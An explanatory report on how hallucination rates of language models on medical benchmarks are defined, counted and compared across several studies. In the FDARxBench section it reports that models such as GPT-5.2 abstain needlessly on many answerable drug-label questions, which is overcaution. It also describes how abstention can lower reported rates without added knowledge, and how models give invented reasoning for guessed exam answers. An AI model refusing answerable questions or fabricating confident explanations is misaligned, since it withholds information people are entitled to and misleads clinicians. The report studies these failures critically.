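# Hallucination Rates of Large Language Models on Medical Question Answering Benchmarks

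## What counts as a hallucination in a medical answer?

Large language models usually answer medical questions fluently and confidently, but some answers include a drug that does not exist, a trial that nobody ran, or a dose that contradicts a leaflet the user pasted in. Researchers call such statements hallucinations and have built benchmarks to count them. Published rates vary widely, in part because research groups disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

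### How a model answers, and how a benchmark marks the answer

A model writes its reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far (the question, any accompanying document, and the words already written), calculates a probability for every fragment that could come next, and picks one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts the next words of books, articles and web pages well. Further training on examples of good answers turns the model into an assistant. The model does not look statements up as it writes. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) points out that text completion produces perfect grammar even where the content departs from the facts or from the user's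 instructions.

Developers can add retrieval, which fetches documents from a collection or the web and gives them to the model before it answers. They can also use a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Both methods can change how often errors occur, but neither prevents all of them.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run it on their own machines. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. A medical model, which may be open or closed, has had extra training on medical text or questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2 is closed, while Meerkat-7B is a version of Mistral-7B, a general open-weight model, with further training on medical exam questions.

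A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models face the same test. The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, includes 12,723 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025, *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*). These questions are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a document or search. PubMedQA questions are source-given, meaning each comes with source material, in this case the abstract of a research article. Some benchmarks also use false-premise questions, which contain an invented or wrong medical detail that a good answer should reject.

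Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key, but free-text answers must be graded by a clinician or an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. The grader often splits a long answer into claims that can each be checked. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or by replying that the answer is unknown or not in the source. The hallucination rate is the share of units (answers, claims or grading criteria) that the benchmark marks as hallucinated.

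### Faithful to the text, or true about the world

An answer can be judged on faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied text, and separately on truth, which is agreement with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the agency rejected the vaccine is unfaithful. If the article had wrongly given the year as 2015, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, and one that corrected it without comment would be true but unfaithful.

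*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division and further splits failures of truth into statements that contradict established knowledge and statements that look factual but that no real-world evidence can confirm. An invented clinical trial typically belongs to the second group, because nobody ran the trial and so no source contradicts it.

Researchers first used the word hallucination for output that was unfaithful to its source in tasks such as summarisation and translation, where the source is always available. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning widened as models grew more capable, until many papers used the word for any fluent content that is factually wrong. Healthcare is one of its examples, because a medical model often has to rely on implicit knowledge of the field and has no single authoritative document to follow.

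### Four definitions and one answer

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. They are concerned about its effect on clinical decisions and patients. They include output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or poorly grounded in reliable sources, and their taxonomy covers outdated guidelines, broken chains of reasoning and fabricated research. For example, an answer counts as a hallucination if it attributes heart failure mainly to lung infections, or if it prescribes amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy.

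In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) of the US National Institutes of Health note that medical question answering has no broadly accepted definition of hallucination. They adopt a very wide one that covers any response containing plausible but nonfactual content, false or fabricated information, anything inaccurate, irrelevant or senseless, or content unfaithful to the instructions. Their introduction gives a narrower scoring rule. Every question comes from a textbook paragraph, and any content in the answer that the paragraph does not support counts as hallucination.

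*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark, defines hallucination separately from truth. It counts an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the input (intrinsic hallucination). It calls the truth of an output "factuality", which has to be checked against an outside authority. A false answer that matches the training data is therefore not a hallucination, and a hallucination can happen to be true. The benchmark keeps the two separate because a combined score would hide which remedy a model needs. Teaching a model to refuse when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge.

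*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with medical guidelines among its four domains, defines hallucination purely as a lack of grounding, whether in supplied documents or in what the model learned. It excludes reasoning errors, retrieval errors and errors caused by outdated or skewed training data. Because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned from other sources, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article is weak evidence of hallucination. They instead require the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A claim fails if the judge cannot confirm the source, or if the source does not support what the model attributes to it.

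An invented example shows how much these rules differ. A user gives a model one line from a leaflet, "Adults start metformin at 500 mg once or twice a day, with meals", and asks for the starting dose of this diabetes drug. The model replies, "Taken alone, metformin rarely causes low blood sugar. Adults start at 5,000 mg a day, as the 2024 Geneva Metformin Guideline recommends." The statement about blood sugar is true, but it is not in the leaflet line and the model cites no source for it. The dose is wrong, and the guideline does not exist.

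| Rule | True remark, no source | Wrong dose | Invented guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Passes | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Colelough and colleagues, formal definition | Passes as true, could fail as irrelevant | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Colelough and colleagues, textbook rule | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | Hallucination: the input does not support it | Hallucination | Hallucination |
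| Fan and colleagues, marking rule | Not counted | Hallucination, as one claim with the guideline | Same claim as the dose |

In the bottom row, the judge that Fan and colleagues built extracts only claims that carry a reference, so it leaves out the uncited remark. It treats the dose and the guideline as a single claim, which fails. Depending on the method, the same reply therefore contains two hallucinations in three statements, three in three, or one in one.

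Without the leaflet line, the verdicts of Bang and colleagues change. The remark about blood sugar is no longer a hallucination, because it agrees with medical texts in the training data. The verdict on the dose depends on what the model learned. If 5,000 mg came from a faulty web page, the answer is false but not a hallucination. Only the guideline is a hallucination in every case. To get similarly clear cases, their benchmark uses medicine names made up by recombining words from a list of about 250,000 real products. Because these medicines don't exist and aren't in the training data, any description of them is invented.

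The definitions differ more sharply on outdated advice. Kim and colleagues count a superseded dose as a hallucination because it misleads a doctor today. Fan and colleagues exclude it as a fault of the training data, and Bang and colleagues classify it as a factuality problem. Under the textbook rule, if the textbook is out of date, an answer that repeats it passes and one that corrects it fails. The definitions also differ on reasoning errors. Kim and colleagues give these errors their own category in their taxonomy, whereas Fan and colleagues treat 1+1=3 as faulty reasoning that should be tested separately.

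Most omissions are not counted as hallucinations. An answer that gives the right dose of metformin but leaves out that people with severe kidney disease should not take it may contain no false sentence, so a judge who checks claims one by one finds nothing wrong. Colelough and colleagues come closest to catching omissions, by asking questions that require complete lists. When asked for the contraindications to metformin (the conditions that make the drug potentially harmful), six of their eight models left out true entries or added unsupported ones. Theirs is also the only group of the four to include irrelevance in its definition of hallucination.

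Kim and colleagues' definition is the most natural one for a patient, since an outdated dose can do harm wherever it came from. It is probably also the hardest to apply consistently, because deciding what is misleading takes clinical judgement in each case. Comparing a sentence with a paragraph or a citation is a more limited task.

### Why an exam mark is not a hallucination rate

Developers often present exam scores as evidence of medical competence, and it is tempting to read the missing points as the hallucination rate. Guessing is enough to break that reading. Take an exam with four options per question and a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is

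k + (1 − k)/4.

With k = 0.8 this gives 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. A score of 85% therefore fits a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the other 20%, getting a quarter of those right by chance. If it gave a confident explanation for every guess, 20% of its answers would rest on invented reasoning, but only 15% would be marked wrong. A model that knew the same 80% and abstained on the rest would assert nothing false but would score five points lower.

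Models can score above chance on questions whose answers they don't know, as Griot and colleagues found when they built an exam on which k should be zero. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote notes on its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all, which they also translated into French. The tested models averaged 63.8% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 questions each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

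The answer options themselves partly explain this. Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the options without the question, and it still picked the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the question was included. They also read a sample of its written reasoning. Sometimes the model applied rules from real autoimmune diseases, and sometimes it used exam technique, such as preferring a highly specific option when the others were generic. It also made up facts, for example that a fictional scan was the most specific test for a fictional disease. These inventions mostly led to wrong options but occasionally to the right one, which gets full credit when answers are scored against a key.

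If a model did as well on real questions outside its knowledge as the tested models did on the Glianorex questions, it could score 85% while knowing only about 59% of the material. The actual effect is probably smaller, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left cues that other language models pick up. Griot and colleagues concede that some of this bias may remain but argue that the physicians' low scores make it unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, two physicians could miss such cues. The study is good evidence that models can score far above chance without knowing the subject, but weaker evidence of how far above chance they score on real exam questions outside their knowledge.

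For their main comparison, Griot and colleagues used the probability that each model assigned to the answer options. This common method requires no written answer, so it also cannot reveal invented sentences.

Someone has to read the explanations to get a hallucination rate from an exam. Andrei and colleagues gave 437 anaesthesiology questions to four closed models in October 2025, asked them to identify all correct options and explain their reasoning, and read the explanations for part of the set. The questions came from a French exam for nurse anaesthetists (100), the European Diploma in Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care (219) and an online practice version of the diploma (118). Mean marks ranged from 86% to 94%.

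For the nurse exam and the diploma, two examiners jointly reviewed every answer that did not get full marks to find out why. They recorded a hallucination when the model had apparently understood the question but still gave incorrect, fabricated or unsupported medical information. They recorded confusion when the model had misread ambiguous or complex wording but otherwise reasoned soundly.

| Model | Nurse exam: mark | Hallucination | Confusion | Diploma: mark | Hallucination | Confusion |
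|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 11% | 8% | 89% | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 16% | 13% | 89% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 18.3% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 92% | 16% | 8% | 87% | 20.1% | 26.9% |

The differences in hallucination rate between the models were not statistically significant. The gap between marks and error rates is more informative. GPT-5 lost 14% of the marks on the diploma, yet the examiners found a hallucination or confusion in almost half of its answers. This is because each option earns credit separately, so an answer that misjudges one option out of five loses a fifth of the marks for that question, but the whole answer goes in an error category.

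The rates also depend heavily on how the examiners separated hallucination from confusion. If confusion were included, the diploma rates would rise from 14–20% to 38–49%. The examiners reached their verdicts together, so the study does not measure how often two independent readers would agree on the category. They also did not review answers with full marks, so an answer that chose all the right options but supported them with an invented fact counted as free of hallucination.

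## How does a benchmark turn answers into a rate?

The anaesthesiology examiners counted whole answers, so an explanation with one invented fact added as much to the rate as an explanation with five. Counting sentences instead would have given a much lower percentage for the same explanations. Benchmark designers make several other choices, and most of these can also change the rate.

### From question to verdict

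For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) prepared 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, 100 about patients from published case reports and 60 about specific facts such as treatment thresholds. A language model drafted the questions, and a practising internist reviewed them all and corrected 40. Half of the questions concern the newest guideline, on heart valve disease, published in 2025. Models have had the least chance to learn this guideline, so the weighting probably gives a higher hallucination rate than an even split would. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) selected for difficulty more directly in *AA-Omniscience*, a general test of factual recall, by trying their questions on leading models. Neither study's rate would hold for the questions patients usually ask.

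The designers must also decide what the model may see. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the question and used the guidelines only to check its answers, so they tested recall rather than reading. They asked for six or seven sentences with exact thresholds and no hedging, because a checker can miss an error in vague wording. These instructions produce plenty of claims to check, but they also push the model to commit to an answer where it might have expressed doubt.

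A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims. It set aside claims about the individual patient, such as age, because no guideline can confirm them. How finely a model splits an answer affects the rate. For example, an answer might say "Give apixaban 50 mg twice a day", which is ten times the usual dose of this blood thinner. One claim out of one fails if the model keeps the sentence whole, but one out of three fails if it splits the sentence into drug, dose and frequency.

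For each remaining claim, a search program fetched the five guideline passages closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4.1-mini classified the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model has no evidence to confirm a true claim. Masimov and colleagues flagged only refuted claims, checked the flags by hand, and found that about half were real errors.

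Benchmarks differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives two versions of each rate. The strict rate counts only claims that the reference contradicts, while the ordinary rate also counts claims that it doesn't address. If a reference supports 70 of 80 claims, contradicts 4 and doesn't address 6, the strict rate is 5% and the ordinary rate is 12.5%. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), the judge checks the unresolved claims a second time, against 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. A claim counts as fabricated only if neither source can settle it.

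Some benchmarks score answers by criteria instead of claims. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches about four criteria to each question, and an LLM judge marks which ones the answer meets. For a patient with chest pain and sweating, one criterion is that the answer must not recommend only rest at home.

### Four formulas

The simplest formula counts answers:

hallucinated answers / all answers

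Another counts claims:

hallucinated claims / checkable claims

Suppose a model gives ten answers of eight claims each. Four of the 80 claims are bad, two in one answer and two in another. The rate is 4/80 = 5% by claim and 2/10 = 20% by answer. The rate by claim would still be 5% if the four bad claims were distributed differently, but the rate by answer would be 10% if they were all in one answer and 40% if they were in four different answers.

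The gap between the per-answer and per-claim rates grows with the length of the answers. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 34% of eight-claim answers contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). With 30 claims per answer, the figure is 79%. A model that starts to write longer answers can therefore have a higher per-answer rate even though each claim is as reliable as before. Padding answers with safe, obvious statements, however, can lower the per-claim rate.

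Claim rates also depend on how the designers average. They can pool all the claims, or they can calculate the share of bad claims in each answer and average those shares. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* uses the second method, with one share for each case. If a short answer has one bad claim out of two and a long answer has one out of 18, pooling gives 2/20 = 10%. Averaging 50% and 5.6% gives about 28%, because both answers count equally. Fan and colleagues pool claims but check at most five from each response, which limits the weight of long responses.

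For benchmarks with criteria, the formula is:

unmet criteria / all criteria

An answer that meets two of its three criteria has a hallucination rate of 33%. This scoring can count an omission as a hallucination. One sample question from Lu and colleagues asks about an invented tumour index called CRHI. The answer must not accept the index as standard, must not make up values for it, and must discuss kidney function. An answer that rejects the index and invents nothing still has a hallucination rate of 33% if it leaves out kidney function.

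The last formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

wrong answers / all answers that were not correct

This formula divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. If a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and abstains on 10, it is wrong on 22% of all questions, but its rate by this formula is 22/(22 + 10) = 69%. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it does not give the right one. Jackson and colleagues use this formula, with partly correct answers also in the denominator, and so does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of healthcare assistants.

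Reading this number as an ordinary error rate can be badly misleading. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. This means it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, the same share as the invented model with the 69% rate. Haiku's rate is lower because it gave partial answers or abstained on most of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

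### The same notes, counted two ways

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two rates for the same outputs, although it studies note-writing rather than question answering. Nurses at a hospital in Taiwan dictated their observations, and GPT-4o turned the transcripts into structured notes. GPT-4o also judged the notes, splitting each of the 327 into claims and comparing them with a human-typed transcript. The team repeated the test with transcripts from speech recognition software, with and without extra training on nurses' speech.

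| Text given to GPT-4o | Mean share of unsupported claims per note | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.56%) |
| Speech recognition, extra training | 2.51% | 26 (7.95%) |
| Speech recognition, no extra training | 8.98% | 65 (20%) |

The study's method counts claims to calculate the first rate, but a footnote describes that rate as a share of tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes.

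With human transcripts, 299 of the 327 notes had no unsupported claims. Since the mean was 2.35%, an average of about 27% of the claims in each of the other 28 notes must have been unsupported. The notes were probably short, since the average transcript had only 37 Chinese characters, four English words and a few numbers. One unsupported claim out of three or four would produce a rate that high. The trained speech recognition does slightly worse by claim and slightly better by note, so the order of the first two rows also depends on the unit.

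The study's abstract gives only the 2.51% figure, and its discussion calls this a low hallucination "frequency". The 7.95% figure is more useful to a nurse who wants to know how often a note will need correcting.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) counts hallucinations by sentence. Two doctors compared every sentence in 450 notes of medical consultations with the transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was one hallucinated sentence for every 2.4 notes. If these sentences were scattered independently, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The maximum possible share is 42%, which would occur if no note contained more than one.

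The study also gives an omission rate of 3.45%. The doctors found that the notes had left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. There were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one, but the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, so part of that range probably comes from studies using different units.

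### How far chance can move a rate

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that someone might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the model's true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

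where p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96.

If graders flag 17 of 69 answers as hallucinated, the observed rate is 24.6%, with a confidence interval of about 16% to 36% for the true rate. Colelough and colleagues found 1,090 hallucinated answers out of 5,543 when they tested a Llama model, a rate of 19.7% with an interval of 18.6% to 20.7%. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

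Small tests therefore rank models poorly. If graders flag 12 of one model's 69 answers and 21 of another's, the rates are 17% and 30%, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level in a standard test for two separate samples. In the nursing study, the intervals for the two best inputs are 6.0% to 12.1% and 5.5% to 11.4% of notes. These overlap almost completely, so the change in order between the two units is no evidence that either input is better.

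The formula also assumes that the units are independent, and claims from one answer often are not. A model that has confused two drugs may get the dose, side effects and contraindications all wrong. Eighty claims from ten answers therefore carry less information than 80 claims from 80 answers, and an interval calculated as if the claims were independent is too narrow. Repeated tests of the same questions raise a similar problem. Masimov and colleagues ran their 160 questions three times under each of four search set-ups, and the 606 flags they collected came from only 160 distinct claims.

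A confidence interval accounts only for this kind of chance, so it does not widen if the judge makes mistakes or the questions are unusually hard.

### Abstentions, repeated runs and prompts

A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong answers and 10 abstentions can lower its hallucination rate without gaining any medical knowledge. If a new instruction makes it abstain on ten more questions, eight of which it would have got wrong and two right, its wrong answers fall from 22 to 14 and its right answers from 68 to 66.

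| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 68, 22, 10 | 66, 14, 20 |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 22% | 14% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 24.4% | 17.5% |
| Wrong answers out of all not correct | 69% | 41% |

All three rates fall, although the model now gives two fewer correct answers. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the shares of correct answers and abstentions. Instructions also affect the rate. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident, which encourages abstention.

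An answer that only declines contains no checkable claims, so it drops out of a pooled claim rate. Under a list of criteria, the same answer passes every item that forbids something and fails every item that requires something. The benchmark must also detect abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* uses keyword patterns for common phrases, such as a statement that the information is insufficient, so it could count an abstention in unexpected words as a hallucination.

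The same model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. Masimov and colleagues ran each search set-up three times. Of the confirmed errors each set-up caught, it flagged only about 12% in all three runs and more than half in just one. Each run had a new answer and new verdicts, so both the writing model and the checking model contributed to the variation. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, whereas three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A study that counts an error if any run finds it will therefore report far more errors than a study with one run.

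A model's overall score can stay steady even when its individual answers vary between runs. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models, the overall scores barely changed. With 6,000 questions, the changes that raise a score largely cancel those that lower it.

The language of the input can change the rate by more than chance would explain. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model extracted short statements about patients from interview notes. When it used the original Korean notes, 301 of 997 statements (30.2%) contained something the notes did not support, compared with 134 of 1,003 (13.4%) when it used English translations. Some of the errors were mistranslations, such as calling a patient's mother a grandmother.

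Changes to the prompt and workflow can have an even larger effect. Asgari and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 on the same 25 transcripts, with the randomness setting at zero. With a structured prompt, the notes contained 9 hallucinations. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the notes from it, they contained 54. The overall rate of 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, one of which used notes written by clinicians. The fact-extraction experiment accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations but only 25 of the 450 notes.

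## How often do models go beyond the medical text they are given?

When a question includes the source text, graders can easily recognise an unsupported statement, and an error is hard to attribute to missing knowledge. Published error rates on such questions still range from a few per cent of answers to almost two-thirds, depending on the model, the length of the text and what the graders count as an error.

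### Professionals' questions and regulators' documents

The highest rates come from PlaceboBench, which Blue Guardrails describes in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. The company took 69 questions that health professionals had sent to drug information centres and paired them with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven models answered every question, for a total of 483 answers. Human annotators marked the exact passages in each answer that the documents did not support. Depending on the model, between 24% and 65% of the answers contained at least one such passage.

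The company also mentions that a program flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time, so about 45% of all the answers, or roughly 217, contained a hallucination. With 69 answers per model, the lowest rate is about 17 answers and the highest is about 45. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are 16% to 36% and 53% to 75%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the best and worst models, though it could easily explain the order of models with similar rates. These rates count answers that contain any hallucination, so the share of individual claims that are unsupported could be much lower.

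The news site AI-Radar reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven models, at about 65% given the company's range. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a lower rate, but AI-Radar gives no figure for it. Opus 4.6 tended to add clinical protocols or tests that were not in the documents, probably to make its answers more complete. For example, if a document gave only a reduced dose for patients with kidney disease, the answer might add weekly blood tests.

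Studies differ on whether such an addition counts as a hallucination. PlaceboBench counts it because the documents do not support it. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks biomedical answers claim by claim, would not count it, because its hallucination rate, like the strict rate in the legal study, covers only claims that the evidence contradicts.

In 189 of the 483 cases, the model received more than 55,000 characters of documents, or roughly 9,000 words of English. PlaceboBench therefore tests searching as well as reading, which is realistic for someone who has to consult several regulatory documents.

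Blue Guardrails sells a hallucination detector and used PlaceboBench to compare it with six competing tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common. That doesn't make the rates wrong, as the questions came from working professionals and people marked the answers. Others can check the marking because the dataset is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. But the 69 questions were sent to drug information centres and are probably harder than the average question about a medicine, since professionals tend to ask for help when the answer isn't obvious.

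### One textbook question in five

A much shorter text does not guarantee a low rate. Colelough and colleagues found a rate of 19.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model working from single textbook paragraphs. However, the model wrote both the question and the answer from each paragraph, rather than answering someone else's questions. Medically trained annotators then compared each pair with its paragraph and could dispute a factual error or leave feedback about a more obvious hallucination.

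The model wrote its questions in seven formats. Two of these were inverse formats, which ask what is not the case, such as which drug is unsafe instead of which is safe. The annotators' flags were very unevenly distributed:

| Format | Pairs | Disputes and feedback | Flags per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 367 | 43 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 289 | 32 |
| Short answer | 448 | 59 | 13 |
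| Short answer, inverse | 813 | 107 | 13 |
| True or false | 897 | 107 | 12 |
| Multi-step | 814 | 91 | 11 |
| Multi-step, inverse | 812 | 82 | 10 |

The flags total 1,102, close to the 1,090 pairs that the study counts as hallucinated. The study therefore seems to have counted nearly every flagged pair as a hallucination, with a few pairs carrying both kinds of flag. Some of the feedback may have been about badly written questions rather than invented facts.

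Lists and multiple-choice questions make up 32% of the pairs but 60% of the flags. In these two formats, the software also added stronger wrong options after the model had written the question. An annotator might object to one of these options because it was correct, which would be a flaw in the exam question but not a hallucinated answer. The 19.7% is probably best read as the share of machine-written exam questions that needed attention, and it is weak evidence of how often the same model would mislead a doctor who asked it a question.

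The study also reports that 98.8% of the pairs received the highest score for "plausibility", and concludes that hallucinated content almost always looks plausible. But the annotators' scale measured relevance to general practice, and a highly relevant pair can still look wrong to a doctor.

In a second experiment, eight models answered the checked questions, and clinicians labelled each answer with the reference answer in view. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. In the first experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters had a rate of 19.7%, more than twice as high.

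The difference is partly because answering a question is a different task from writing one, but the mix of formats may matter as much. The study tabulates clinicians' judgements only for the short-answer and multi-step formats and their inverse versions. In the first experiment, these four formats had 339 flags on 2,887 pairs, or 11.7%, which is not far from 9.3%.

It is unclear which of the eight models in the second experiment produced the 27.1%, because the smallest model of known size is Falcon 3 10B and two others are internal models of unstated size. It is also unclear from the study whether the models could see the textbook paragraph when they answered. If they couldn't, the 9.3% is a closed-book rate and should not be included in a comparison of tests that supply the source text.

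### The same questions with and without the drug label

Asking the same questions with and without the text directly tests what the text contributes. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) did this with 700 US drug labels, the official documents that give a medicine's approved uses, doses and risks. The team included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose assessors use these labels to review applications for generic drugs.

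The benchmark has 17,223 questions. Of these, 9,888 are factual questions with the answer in one section of the label, and 3,400 are multi-step questions that require the model to combine two sections. The other 3,935 are refusal questions, which cannot be answered from the label. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the questions, and the team filtered them with fixed rules and a language model whose instructions drew on feedback from the agency's assessors.

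Each model answered the factual and multi-step questions with no label, with the whole label, and with only the passages that contained the answer. GPT-5.1 graded the answers against reference answers. To pass, an answer had to include all the clinically important information, contradict nothing in the reference, and add no unsupported clinical claims. The first five models in the table are open-weight and the other five are closed.

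| Model | Factual: no label | Whole label | Exact passages | Multi-step: no label | Whole label | Exact passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 50% | 78% | 0.3% | 26% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 53% | 80% | 39% | 42% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9% | 50% | 78% | 15% | 34% | 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20% | 52% | 80% | 39% | 42% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 53% | 79% | 37% | 47% | 80% |
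| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 53% | 78% | 27% | 37% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 56% | 79% | 39% | 43% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 51% | 81% | 44% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 55% | 81% | 52% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 82% | 45% | 42% | 81% |

On factual questions, the average score rises from 22% without the label to 53% with the whole label and 79% with the exact passages. Providing the whole label also reduces the closed models' average lead over the open-weight ones on these questions from 16 percentage points to two, since models that can read the answer rely less on recall.

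A model loses the point if it leaves out an important detail or declines to answer a question that the label answers, so subtracting these scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The results on the refusal questions give an idea of how much this matters.

The team wrote each refusal question by inserting a medical term that does not appear in the label. One example asks how to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, in patients taking New Day, whose label does not mention BNP. The leading models correctly abstained on about 99% of these questions and invented an answer on about 1%. This is the most encouraging result among the tests that supply a source text, although a model can pass just by detecting that a word is missing. Real unanswerable questions are often less obvious, for example when a label covers a drug's use in pregnancy but not in the trimester the doctor asks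 about.

The models achieved this partly by abstaining too often. Xiong and colleagues score refusals with F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

R is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and P is the share of its abstentions that were justified. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.701. If R was 0.99, P must have been about 0.54, so almost half of its abstentions were on questions answerable from the label. If the test used the whole question set, that is about 3,300 needless abstentions, or a quarter of the 13,288 answerable questions. GPT-5.2 failed 49% of the answerable questions when given the whole label, so roughly half of these failures were probably abstentions. Wrong and incomplete answers would then make up about 24% of its replies to answerable questions, and some of these would be hallucinations.

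Xiong and colleagues emphasise precision (P) as their measure of resistance to hallucination, but precision falls when a model abstains needlessly. Inventing an answer to an unanswerable question lowers recall (R) instead. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the best F1 (0.796) because it made fewer needless abstentions, not because it invented fewer answers.

Needless abstention may also explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse on multi-step questions with the whole label than with no label. They could answer from memory without a label, but with one they may have abstained when they failed to find both passages. Llama 3.1 8B probably scored almost zero without a label for a similar reason, since a model that tried to answer would get some questions right by luck or general knowledge.

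The questions have weaknesses too. One multi-step question asks for the peak blood level of a stimulant "compared to the available strength of the oral solution", a comparison few assessors would need to make. GPT-4o-mini wrote the multi-step questions and their reference answers. It also got the highest multi-step score when models were given the exact passages, ahead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It may have benefited from reference answers written in its own style.

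GPT-5.1's grading appears strict. Human annotators reached a consensus on 19 factual answers and accepted 12 of them. GPT-5.1 accepted only eight of those 12, and none of the seven that the annotators rejected. The true scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows, but 19 answers are too few to estimate by how much.

### Finding the passage and combining the evidence

A model's answer is influenced by both the supplied document and its training, and nothing restricts the model to what the document states. The model also has to find the relevant passage, understand the question and combine the evidence, and the benchmarks show errors at each step.

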